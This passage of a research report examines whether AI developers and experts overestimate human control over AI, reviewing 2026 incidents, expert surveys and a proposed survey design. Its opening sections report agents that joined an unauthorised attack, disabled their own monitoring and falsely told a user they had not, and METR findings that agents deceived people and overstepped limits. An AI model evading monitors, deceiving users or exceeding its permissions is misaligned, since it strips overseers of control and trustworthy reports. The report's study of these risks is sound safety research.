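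METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then examined what the agents had done. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. However, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explained in a summary with the same title that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigation therefore provides much evidence about the agents but little about whether OpenAI had good reason to trust its safeguards.

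In October, OpenAI described two more cases, this time in routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team and another removed a monitor, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI did not know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

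These cases show how a good record can mislead a developer. If a monitor raises no alarm for a month, the agents may have behaved well, or one of them may have switched the monitor off. A developer who wrongly assumes the agents behaved well will become more confident of being in control when they should become less confident. This is an inference about how the error could arise, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

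### Why a failure does not prove overconfidence

A developer can suffer a serious failure without having been overconfident. Suppose a company says there is a 1% chance that its agents will escape from a test this year, and they do. An escape is 20 times as likely if the true chance was 20% than if it was 1%, so the company's estimate now looks much too low. If the company had said 20%, the same escape would give little reason to doubt its judgment. If it had given no estimate, nobody could compare its confidence with what happened.

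People who know how something ended also tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error called hindsight bias. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI disclosed that a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June about agents in an earlier evaluation. The staff on duty investigated and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The company later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

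That advice doesn't establish that the staff overrated their control, although in hindsight it looks obvious that they did. They may have accepted what they thought was a small risk, or they may have seen many similar alerts come to nothing. OpenAI's account does not include the probability they had in mind, and they could have decided to continue at many different probabilities.

### What developers and evaluators had put on record

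The best forecast before the July incident came from outside the company. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, and that monitoring quality varied.

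The July incident fits that assessment fairly well. The agents were working on very hard problems, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers in time. So people with inside access were roughly right two months earlier, and OpenAI, as a participant, was well placed to know about the warning. But "plausibly" could mean 10% or 60%, so nobody can calculate how accurate METR was. We also can't infer from METR's view how confident OpenAI's own staff were.

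OpenAI's statements from the same weeks are weaker evidence of overestimated control than they first appear. In its system card of 9 July, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The agents were already on their way to Hugging Face by then, but Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity and that a different, unreleased model did most of the rest. OpenAI was also describing test results, and gave no probability that it would lose control of anything.

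OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) stated on 20 July that the company had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards for several weeks. The next day, OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the break-in. The statement referred to limited internal use of one model under new safeguards, whereas the agents in the July incident were being evaluated without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. Both accounts can therefore be true, and the statement described the past rather than forecasting the future.

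A later statement has a similar weakness. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. An agent running on that model was one of the two that weakened monitoring in October. But much stronger protections can still fail sometimes, and OpenAI didn't say how often to expect that.

Anthropic came closer to a forecast in a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, where it put the overall risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". But "very low" might mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another, the same gap as between the estimates of NASA's engineers and its managers.

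METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed with its conclusion, but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Feynman criticised NASA for drawing a similar inference from safe flights. METR was more careful, because it stated openly how much its confidence depended on the clean record. Heavy public use is reasonable evidence against common failures, but much weaker evidence against a rare failure or one that the model would delay until it had a better opportunity.

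Developers have also expressed many doubts since July. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But statements made after a failure are poor evidence of how confident developers were before it.

### Failures are only part of the record

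Even a full set of forecasts would mislead people who checked only the ones that ended badly. Suppose staff at an AI company let 200 suspicious runs continue in a year, and correctly put the chance of serious harm at 0.5% each time. They should expect about one harmful run a year. That run would make the news, and the staff would look careless even though all 200 estimates were right. If the harm was severe enough, continuing might still have been wrong, but the mistake would be accepting too much risk, not an illusion of control.

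The known failures may also undercount the actual ones. OpenAI took about a week to trace an attack that involved hundreds of its own agents, so it may have missed smaller incidents. Companies also influence what outsiders learn. METR let each participant in its risk assessment withdraw silently before approving the release of any non-public information. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. A count of published incidents could therefore make developers look either more or less overconfident than they are.

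## What do AI experts say about controllability, and what explains their answers?

Incidents reveal little about developers' confidence, so the most direct evidence comes from surveys, interviews and public statements. AI experts disagree enormously about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yampolskiy, who put it at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In Field's own survey, AI safety specialists had much less faith in human control than other researchers did. An illusion of control could explain part of that gap, but no known survey of AI experts has measured illusion of control or locus of control. Several other explanations also fit the answers, and some imply that the worried experts are mistaken.

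### Can people always turn AI off?

Field invited 1,090 people to take the survey, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. About 10% responded, which gave a sample of 111. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed with it. These are the average ratings for that statement and four others:

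| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

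Only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, because all the group's averages are whole numbers divided by seven. Seven ratings with an average of 1.29 add up to 9, so at least five of the seven strongly disagreed and none agreed. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference from the academics. But most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also supported Field's work, and they may have shared reading lists, friends and opinions.

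The industry group was also small, at about 14 people. They were slightly less confident than academics that people can always turn AI off, but slightly more inclined to think the risks are overstated. With so few people, neither difference means much.

Field divides the experts into two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The two groups also differ on whether they want artificial general intelligence. Experts who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AI off at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build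 it.

The evidence for two worldviews consists of correlations between experts' answers. These correlations don't show that experts fall into two camps, because they would also appear if experts were spread fairly evenly between complete trust in human control and complete despair.

The statement about turning AI off is also vague. People may agree with it because they are thinking of today's chatbots, which a company can withdraw in minutes. Others may disagree because they think no company will shut down a system while it is making money, even though it could. Only those who disagree because they expect AI systems to resist or escape doubt control in the sense most relevant to this report.

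### Does mentioning control change the answer?

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest because the researchers answered before AI agents could do much on their own. About 15% of the people contacted took part.

The survey is still useful because it tested the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues randomly gave participants different versions of a question about human extinction. In one version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In another, 661 people estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome.

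Of those asked the broad question, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about control. All the medians for the extinction questions were either 5% or 10%, so these shares imply a median of 5% for the broad question and 10% for the one about control.

Experts asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a higher probability than experts asked about extinction from AI by any cause. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, which also includes cases where a government or terrorist group might use an obedient system to cause extinction. Each expert saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but two random groups of experts should not differ in this direction.

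The doubled median exaggerates the problem, because people like round numbers and the shares differed by only four points. If wording had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. But the broad question includes deliberate misuse, so even identical answers would have been odd. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a clearer case of the same error in the 1980s. People rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, because a specific cause makes an event easier to imagine.

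So experts may become more worried when a question names a failure of control. They might become less worried if it described the safeguards companies use, although Grace and colleagues did not ask such a question. Either effect could easily hide a modest illusion of control or be mistaken for one.

Other answers to the same survey seem to conflict. Participants read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those participants, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet 55% of those who answered a different question attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers may believe that the problem is real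 but that the public is worried about the wrong version of it.

### What experts have said more recently

In a newer and larger survey, few researchers named loss of control as their main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 authors of AI papers, of whom 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, ahead of other misuse and misinformation.

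However, the categories are narrow. Lack of human oversight (1.9%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%) are separate categories. Together with existential risk and control, they make up at most 12% of answers, and probably less, because a single answer could count in up to three categories.

These results are compatible with the 2023 survey, in which 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The surveys measured different things, and a list of people's main worries doesn't show how likely they think each one is. A researcher can think loss of control is quite possible and still worry more about fraud that is already happening.

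O'Donovan and colleagues published the paper in March 2026, but they collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Researchers interviewed in 2025 were more worried, though they were a much smaller and more specialised group. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If AI systems can improve their successors, and those successors can do it faster, progress may become too fast for people to check the results. One academic predicted that humans would become the bottleneck and that companies would "try to remove the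 humans, by all means".

Researchers from the leading companies took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Someone can expect very rapid progress and still trust the people in charge of it, so this difference doesn't show that the company researchers were less confident of control. Field and colleagues recruited many participants from papers and workshops about self-improving AI or through other participants' recommendations, so the group was unusually likely to find the subject important.

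*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) asked the most direct recent question about control, but most of its respondents don't build AI. It surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. A quarter of them put it at 15% or less, and another quarter at 75% or more.

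Much of this spread may come from different ideas of what "outside human control" means. While 87% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only about a quarter gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. Most of the 87% evidently had something less than a catastrophe in mind.

The practitioners were more cautious when asked about a concrete task. When asked whether operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said that it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. The first answer is probably the most sensible one, but respondents can't give it in a survey that asks only for a probability.

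Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so that admission can't explain the high estimates. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unsafe development of superintelligent AI, funded the project. That is a reason to examine the questions carefully, but it doesn't mean the answers are wrong.

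### Warnings from inside the companies

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. It warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Senior executives also signed, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

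The simplest version of the control-bias hypothesis implies that the people closest to AI systems would be complacent about them, and those who signed the statement publicly were not. But the statement is poor evidence of how confident they are, because "a real risk" could mean 1% or 50%. The companies also employ many more people than signed, and those who didn't sign may have been more confident, too busy or afraid of annoying their managers.

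The signatories could also have an illusion of control over their own systems. They blame competition, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Someone could sign the statement while believing that their own company would keep control if its rivals gave it enough time. To find out, researchers would have to ask survey respondents separately about their own company and about the whole industry.

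Individual warnings became blunter in September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that estimate from a researcher whose colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. According to Axios, he called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

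These people have access to information that outsiders lack, so their warnings deserve attention. But journalists report a warning of extinction more readily than a researcher's opinion that everything is probably fine, so nobody can tell from the reported statements what a typical employee believes.

Opinion among researchers more generally may have shifted as well. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But support for this policy doesn't imply a particular judgment about controllability. A researcher might want a slowdown because of unemployment, or because even a 2% chance of losing control seems too high.

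### Why are some experts more confident than others?

An illusion of control is one of several reasons why some experts might trust human control more than others do. The difficulty is that most of these explanations predict similar patterns:

| Explanation | Who should be most confident | What else could produce this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | People who build AI systems and safeguards | They know more, or confident people choose these jobs |
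| Unfamiliarity with safety arguments | People who have never studied the arguments | Worried people are more likely to study them |
| Different ideas of what AI is | People who expect AI to remain a tool | People who already feel in control may prefer to see AI as a tool |
| Employers' interests | People whose employers benefit from public confidence | Their work has taught them something true about AI |

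If building AI gives people an illusion of control, company staff should be more confident than equally knowledgeable outsiders. The surveys show little sign of this. Field's industry respondents were no more confident than academics about turning AI off. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a short account of the survey by O'Donovan's team, Karanam reports that about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry worried most about existential risk. But researchers at companies were more likely than academics to agree that the public worries too much about AI.

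None of this rules out an illusion of control. "Industry" covers many people who apply AI to shopping or logistics and have never worked on a safeguard for a highly capable system. Company staff may also have seen alarming behaviour that the public never hears about, which could offset the illusion. The evidence still lacks a separate measurement of the bias, such as a button task, that researchers could compare with people's views on AI.

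O'Donovan and colleagues expected the people closest to AI to be more uncertain about it. They draw on an idea from the sociology of science that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people trust a technology more if they don't see the messy work behind it. NASA's engineers and managers fit that idea well. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea for AI, but in their comparison with the public, the researchers were less worried. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 28% of people in an earlier British survey.

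Field favours unfamiliarity as an explanation. The most striking evidence concerns "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

The safety researchers may account for much of this gap. Suppose that 20 people knew the term, as the percentages roughly imply, and that 3 of them agreed. If the 20 included all seven safety researchers, and none of the seven agreed, then 3 of the other 13 did, or 23%. The difference between 23% and 41% could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

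Parts of Field's summary also make ignorance look more important than the detailed results do. In those results, 21% of the experts knew well or fairly well what "instrumental convergence" is, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. Field also describes the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern as strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people.

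In the 2023 survey, participants who had thought more about AI risks also gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have thought about the risks because they were already worried. Reading a short text on AI safety barely changed the opinions of Field's participants. This is some evidence against the idea that they had never heard the arguments, though a few minutes of reading can't replace years of study.

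People's ideas of what AI is may matter more. About half of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Around 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and 2% named hype. Among those who thought it was not inevitable, 1% named existential risk or alignment and 10% named hype. An expert who expects AI to remain a limited tool does not need to overestimate human abilities to be very confident that people can control it.

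Still, this explanation doesn't fit all of Field's results. Safety researchers and academics were 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn AI off, but only 0.36 points apart on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and 0.52 on whether it will lack goals of its own. So they seem to disagree more about whether people could stop an AI system than about what it would try to do. An illusion of control among the academics would explain that pattern, but so would better knowledge or excessive pessimism among the seven safety researchers.

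Employers' interests might affect experts' answers in two ways. Company staff may say something reassuring without believing it, or they may come to believe it because they would otherwise have to give up a well-paid job. The second is motivated reasoning, which overlaps with the self-esteem explanation of the illusion of control. Both would make staff sound confident that AI can be controlled, at least as long as that confidence is good for business.

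In 2026 many of them sounded alarmed instead. Self-interest could still explain this, because alarm can also be good for business. Strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones, and warning that a product could escape human control implies that it is very powerful. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* describes experts' doubts about the proposed slowdown and China's complaint that it was a "Cold War tactic". If self-interest can produce both confidence and alarm, researchers need to specify in advance which one they expect from whom. Anonymous surveys would also help, because people gain little from giving misleading answers that nobody can trace to them.

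Wording and participation complicate every comparison, and wording can have a large effect. In the 2023 survey, some participants estimated the chance of a milestone within a fixed number of years, while others estimated how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. The estimated wait for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 34 years with the first method and 17 with the second.

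Who chooses to respond could matter just as much, because most of the experts whom researchers contact don't reply. Suppose that people who think AI can always be turned off find a survey about AI safety boring and are half as likely to answer it. Field's 35% would then correspond to 52% of everyone invited. If they were instead twice as likely to answer, perhaps because they were tired of hearing predictions of catastrophe, the figure would be 21%. Grace and colleagues reduced this problem by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. They found no sign that nonresponse had distorted their results much, but they didn't have the views of the 85% who didn't reply.

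### Could the worried experts be too pessimistic?

Safety specialists may be more worried than other AI researchers because they know more, but they may also have become specialists because they were already worried. Suppose that, out of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 put the chance of losing control at 50% and the other 900 put it at 5%. If half of the first group and 1% of the second go into safety work, the specialists' average estimate will be 43% and everyone else's will be about 7%, although nobody has changed their mind. The average for the whole field is 9.5%, so a journalist who interviewed only specialists would report a figure more than four times as high.

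Safety specialists' work could push their risk estimates up further. A safety tester who spends the week trying to make a model misbehave sees many more failures than an ordinary user. If frequent success makes people feel more in control, frequent failure may make them feel less in control than they are. Safety specialists also depend on the danger for their funding and status, as company staff depend on the product. Nobody has tested whether either of these affects specialists' estimates.

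There is better evidence that people overestimate small probabilities of disaster. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38%. In related research, the public's answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format of the question, and people gave far lower estimates if they first saw examples of very unlikely events.

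Some experts may answer "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Someone who means one in a thousand but answers 5% has overstated the risk by a factor of 50. But the superforecasters aren't a reliable standard either. They earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within months or a few years, which gave them little practice in judging whether machines that don't exist yet can be controlled.

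Vivid incidents can also inflate fear. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and 700 AI agents attacking a company is a memorable example. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. They have long experience of break-ins that looked frightening but turned out to be manageable. That experience would mislead them if highly capable AI systems were harder to stop than human hackers, but it's a useful corrective to the idea that every escape is a step towards extinction.

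The July 2026 incident was evidence about whether AI can be controlled, so an expert could reasonably have become more worried after it. Suppose an expert had thought there was a 10% chance that current methods of control are fundamentally inadequate, and that such an incident was three times as likely if they are inadequate as if they aren't. The expert should then have moved to 25%. Moving to 60% would make sense only if the incident was more than 13 times as likely, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much more likely it was.

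Publicity about AI risk doesn't always make experts more pessimistic. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters warning of disaster appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues. But the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median estimate stayed at 5%. Grace and colleagues invited researchers from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. An actual attack may affect people much more than an open letter does, but no one is known to have asked the same experts the same questions before and after July 2026.

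## How could a survey of AI experts detect the bias?

To find out whether an illusion of control makes AI experts too confident, researchers would have to measure the illusion separately from the experts' opinions about AI. The design below is this report's own proposal, and no one has tried it. Researchers would measure how prone each expert is to the illusion, vary who controls an imaginary AI system, and collect forecasts that can be checked within a year.

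### Measuring the trait

Researchers should measure locus of control, desire for control and the illusion of control, because an expert who wants control, or has it, could easily be mistaken for one who overestimates it. Of the measures proposed here, only the button-and-light task can reveal the illusion.

*The Internal–External Locus of Control Short Scale–4 (IE-4)* (Nießen, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) tests a four-statement questionnaire on locus of control that takes less than 30 seconds. That would suit busy experts, but so few statements can give unreliable scores. *The mediating role of self-esteem in the association between locus of control*, a study of women in five Arab countries, reports a reliability of 0.34 for the two internal statements and 0.46 for the two external ones. If a trial run with AI researchers gave similarly low figures, Levenson's 24-statement questionnaire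 would be worth the extra two or three minutes.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues (2026) gave the four statements to 2,522 people in Germany and found that this habit distorted the results (*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*). Subtracting the external score from the internal one removes the distortion if the habit adds the same amount to every answer. But Nießen and colleagues advise against combining the two scores, so researchers should choose a method before they see the data.

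The usual questionnaire for desire for control has 20 statements, such as "I enjoy having control over my own destiny". *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master* reports that its reliability was between 0.73 and 0.81 among American, German and Japanese students. *Dimensions of control and their relation to disordered eating behaviours* used the same questionnaire and a separate one about mastery, with statements such as "I can do about anything I really set my mind to". Researchers can therefore ask about both wanting control and having it in one survey.

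To measure the illusion itself, Griffiths, Shehabi and colleagues used a version of the button task that takes a little over five minutes in *Superstition predicts perception of illusory control*. The task has 40 rounds, and the light comes on in about 60% of them. The computer draws from two identical sets of 20 outcomes, each with 12 lights, using one set for rounds with a press and the other for rounds without. For anyone who presses exactly 20 times, the light therefore comes on exactly as often with a press as without. Participants then rate their control from 0 to 100. The average rating among 153 students was 35.4, and 117 of them gave a rating of at least 10.

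Griffiths and colleagues told people to press the button in about half of the rounds. An AI survey should do the same and record how often each expert presses. In *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, believers developed stronger illusions because they used the supposed cause more often. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* excluded people who always or never acted, since they couldn't compare what happened when they acted with what happened when they didn't. Researchers should also ask experts how often the light came on, to separate a false belief about control from a false memory of success. Ejova and colleagues asked a similar question about wins in their football game.

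For everyone else, the score would be the person's rating of their control minus the contingency they saw. Suppose the light comes on in 20 of the 30 rounds when an expert presses and in 5 of the 10 rounds when the expert doesn't. The contingency is 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17, or 17 points. If the expert reports 35 points of control, 17 of them match the evidence and the other 18 count as an illusion.

AI researchers may find this task too easy. Many of them compare conditional probabilities in their work, and if nearly all of them answered zero, their answers would vary too little to relate to their views on AI. Making the light come on more often and earn a reward would help. Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016), in *Let me take the wheel*, gave 78 Cambridge students four versions of a useless button. The average control rating was 43 when the light came on 75% of the time and students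 won money each time it did, compared with 9 when it came on 25% of the time and they lost money each time it didn't.

It's also unclear how well one score describes a person. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* found higher ratings among people with a gambling disorder, and Griffiths and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 with superstition, so the task captures something that matters outside the laboratory. But ratings tend to fall with repeated testing, and *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* investigated whether everyone improves a little or only some people correct themselves. A task can produce a strong average illusion and still rank individuals poorly, so researchers should test the same people twice before the main survey. Retesting 20 colleagues would not be enough, because random error in such a small sample also affects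 the estimate of the task's stability (Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2025, *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*).

### Changing who is in control

Next, every expert would read about the same imaginary AI system, such as an agent that writes and runs code for days at a time in a closed test environment. A second model would monitor the agent, and staff could cut off its access within ten minutes. The experts would estimate the chance that the agent stays within its limits for a year.

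Researchers would divide experts into groups at random, telling some that their own team controls the agent, some that a rival laboratory does, and some that a regulator does. The description would give all three equally experienced staff. An illusion of control should make experts more confident about their own team. The survey would include the regulator because an engineer who identifies with the whole industry might overrate both companies by the same amount. A fourth group would read about an unnamed team. If the average estimates were 90% for one's own team and 80% for a rival, an estimate of 80% for the unnamed team would mean that experts were favouring their own team, while 90% would mean that they were distrusting their rivals.

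More confidence in one's own team could still be simple optimism. To separate the two, researchers should also ask what the chance would be if the staff did nothing after launching the agent. The difference between the two answers is the influence that an expert thinks the staff have, much like contingency in the button task. These invented averages show why it matters:

| | Own team acts | Own team does nothing | Rival acts | Rival does nothing |
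|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 90% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| General optimism about one's own team | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

Both kinds of expert give their own team a 90% chance of success and the rival team an 80% chance. But experts with the illusion think their own team's actions add 30 percentage points and the rival's add 20, while the optimists think each team's actions add 20.

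Regressive estimates could also produce a gap. In the earlier example based on Moore and Healy's theory, staff put their own company 12 points above its rivals when true control was high, and 12 points below when it was low. Half of each group should therefore read about strong safeguards and half about weak ones. Suppose an illusion adds 10 points to people's estimates for their own team in both versions. The gaps become 22 points in favour of their own team and 2 points against it, and their average is 10, the size of the illusion. The effects of regression cancel exactly only if the two versions are equally far from what people expected beforehand, so researchers would have to pretest the descriptions.

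A harder problem is that experts chose their own teams. An engineer may have joined a company because it seemed unusually competent, much as some people in Klusowski and colleagues' experiments already had a favourite box. Randomizing the scenarios doesn't remove the engineer's belief.

Researchers could invent two equally good teams, A and B. A third of the experts would rate both teams before having any connection with either, a third after being randomly put in charge of one, and a third after choosing one to lead. Researchers would then take the higher of each person's two ratings and compare the averages across the groups. If the average was 82% in the first group and 87% in the other two, being in charge would have raised confidence. If it was 82% in all three, a preference for one's own team would only reflect earlier beliefs.

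Measuring the effect of real jobs would take a longer study. Researchers could survey doctoral students shortly before they graduate and again a year later. Suppose that average confidence that advanced AI can be controlled rose from 75% to 80% among those who joined AI companies, and from 65% to 66% among those who stayed in universities. Ten points of the final 14-point gap existed before anyone started work, so at most 4 could be an effect of the job. Those 4 points could reflect new knowledge, an illusion of control, or both.

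The format of the question matters too. In one of Klusowski and colleagues' experiments, when people had to enter numbers, 16.7% of those who chose their box and 10.3% of those who did not gave it a higher chance than the others. When people could answer "more likely", "equally likely" or "less likely", the shares were 5.1% and 7.0%. An effect that appears only in percentages may reflect how people use numbers more than what they believe, so some experts should answer in words. Researchers should also check that people understand who is in control. Monson and colleagues excluded the 2.7% of their participants who failed three simple questions about the task.

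### Forecasts that can be wrong

A scenario has no correct answer, so it can show that experts treat their own team differently but not that they are too confident. Forecasts of real events can show overconfidence. For example, experts might estimate the chance that, by the end of 2027, a particular company's AI agent gains access to an outside computer system without permission and the company or a government publicly confirms it. Researchers would ask about many companies and several kinds of failure.

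Suppose the average forecast for 12 such events is 10%, and 3 of them happen:

average error = 10% − 3/12 = 10% − 25% = −15 percentage points

The experts' forecasts are 15 points too low, but that isn't clear evidence of overconfidence. If every event really had a 10% chance and they were independent, 3 or more of the 12 would still happen about 11% of the time. Adding more experts wouldn't help, because they would all be forecasting the same 12 events. If 12 of 48 events happened, the error would again be 15 points, but under the same assumptions the chance of 12 or more happening would be about 1 in 450. Real failures are often not independent, since one badly behaved model can cause several of them, so even 48 events would be less informative than this suggests.

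A forecast that is too low looks optimistic, but it can have several causes. The experts may have overrated the safeguards, underrated what AI agents would be able to do, or expected companies not to disclose failures. An expert who thinks a failure has a 40% chance of happening, and that the public would hear of only one failure in four, should forecast a 10% chance of a publicly reported failure. If companies disclosed more than expected, this expert would look complacent despite never having trusted the safeguards. Researchers should therefore ask separately how likely a failure is and how likely the public would be to hear of it.

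The survey should also include unwelcome events that AI developers have little control over, such as new export rules or a shortage of memory chips. If experts' forecasts are 15 percentage points too low for containment failures and 14 points too low for the other events, the experts are probably optimistic in general. A much larger error for containment failures would suggest a bias about control, although the experts could instead be misjudging AI's abilities.

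Forecasts about an expert's own employer would be the most revealing, but also the hardest to get. Staff may know secrets they aren't allowed to use, and some could affect the result themselves. A safer survey would ask everyone about the same list of companies and check whether people are more optimistic about their own employer.

### Relating the answers to the trait

To find out whether people with a stronger illusion are more confident about AI, researchers could fit this equation to the answers:

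J = b₀ + b₁ × illusion + b₂ × locus + b₃ × knowledge + b₄ × employer + b₅ × country + error

J is the percentage chance an expert gives that humans keep control of a clearly described advanced system. Illusion is the expert's score on the button task, and locus is higher for experts with more internal beliefs. Knowledge should be measured with a short quiz on AI safety, since people who say they know a subject may not know it. Employer is 1 for staff at AI companies and 0 for everyone else. Country would need a separate term for each country after the first.

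Each coefficient is the difference in confidence between experts who differ in one respect and are alike in the others:

| Coefficient | What a positive value would mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, illusion | Experts who overrate their control over the light are more confident about AI | Careless reasoning could cause both |
| b₂, locus | Experts who feel in charge of their own lives are more confident | They may have more real influence at work |
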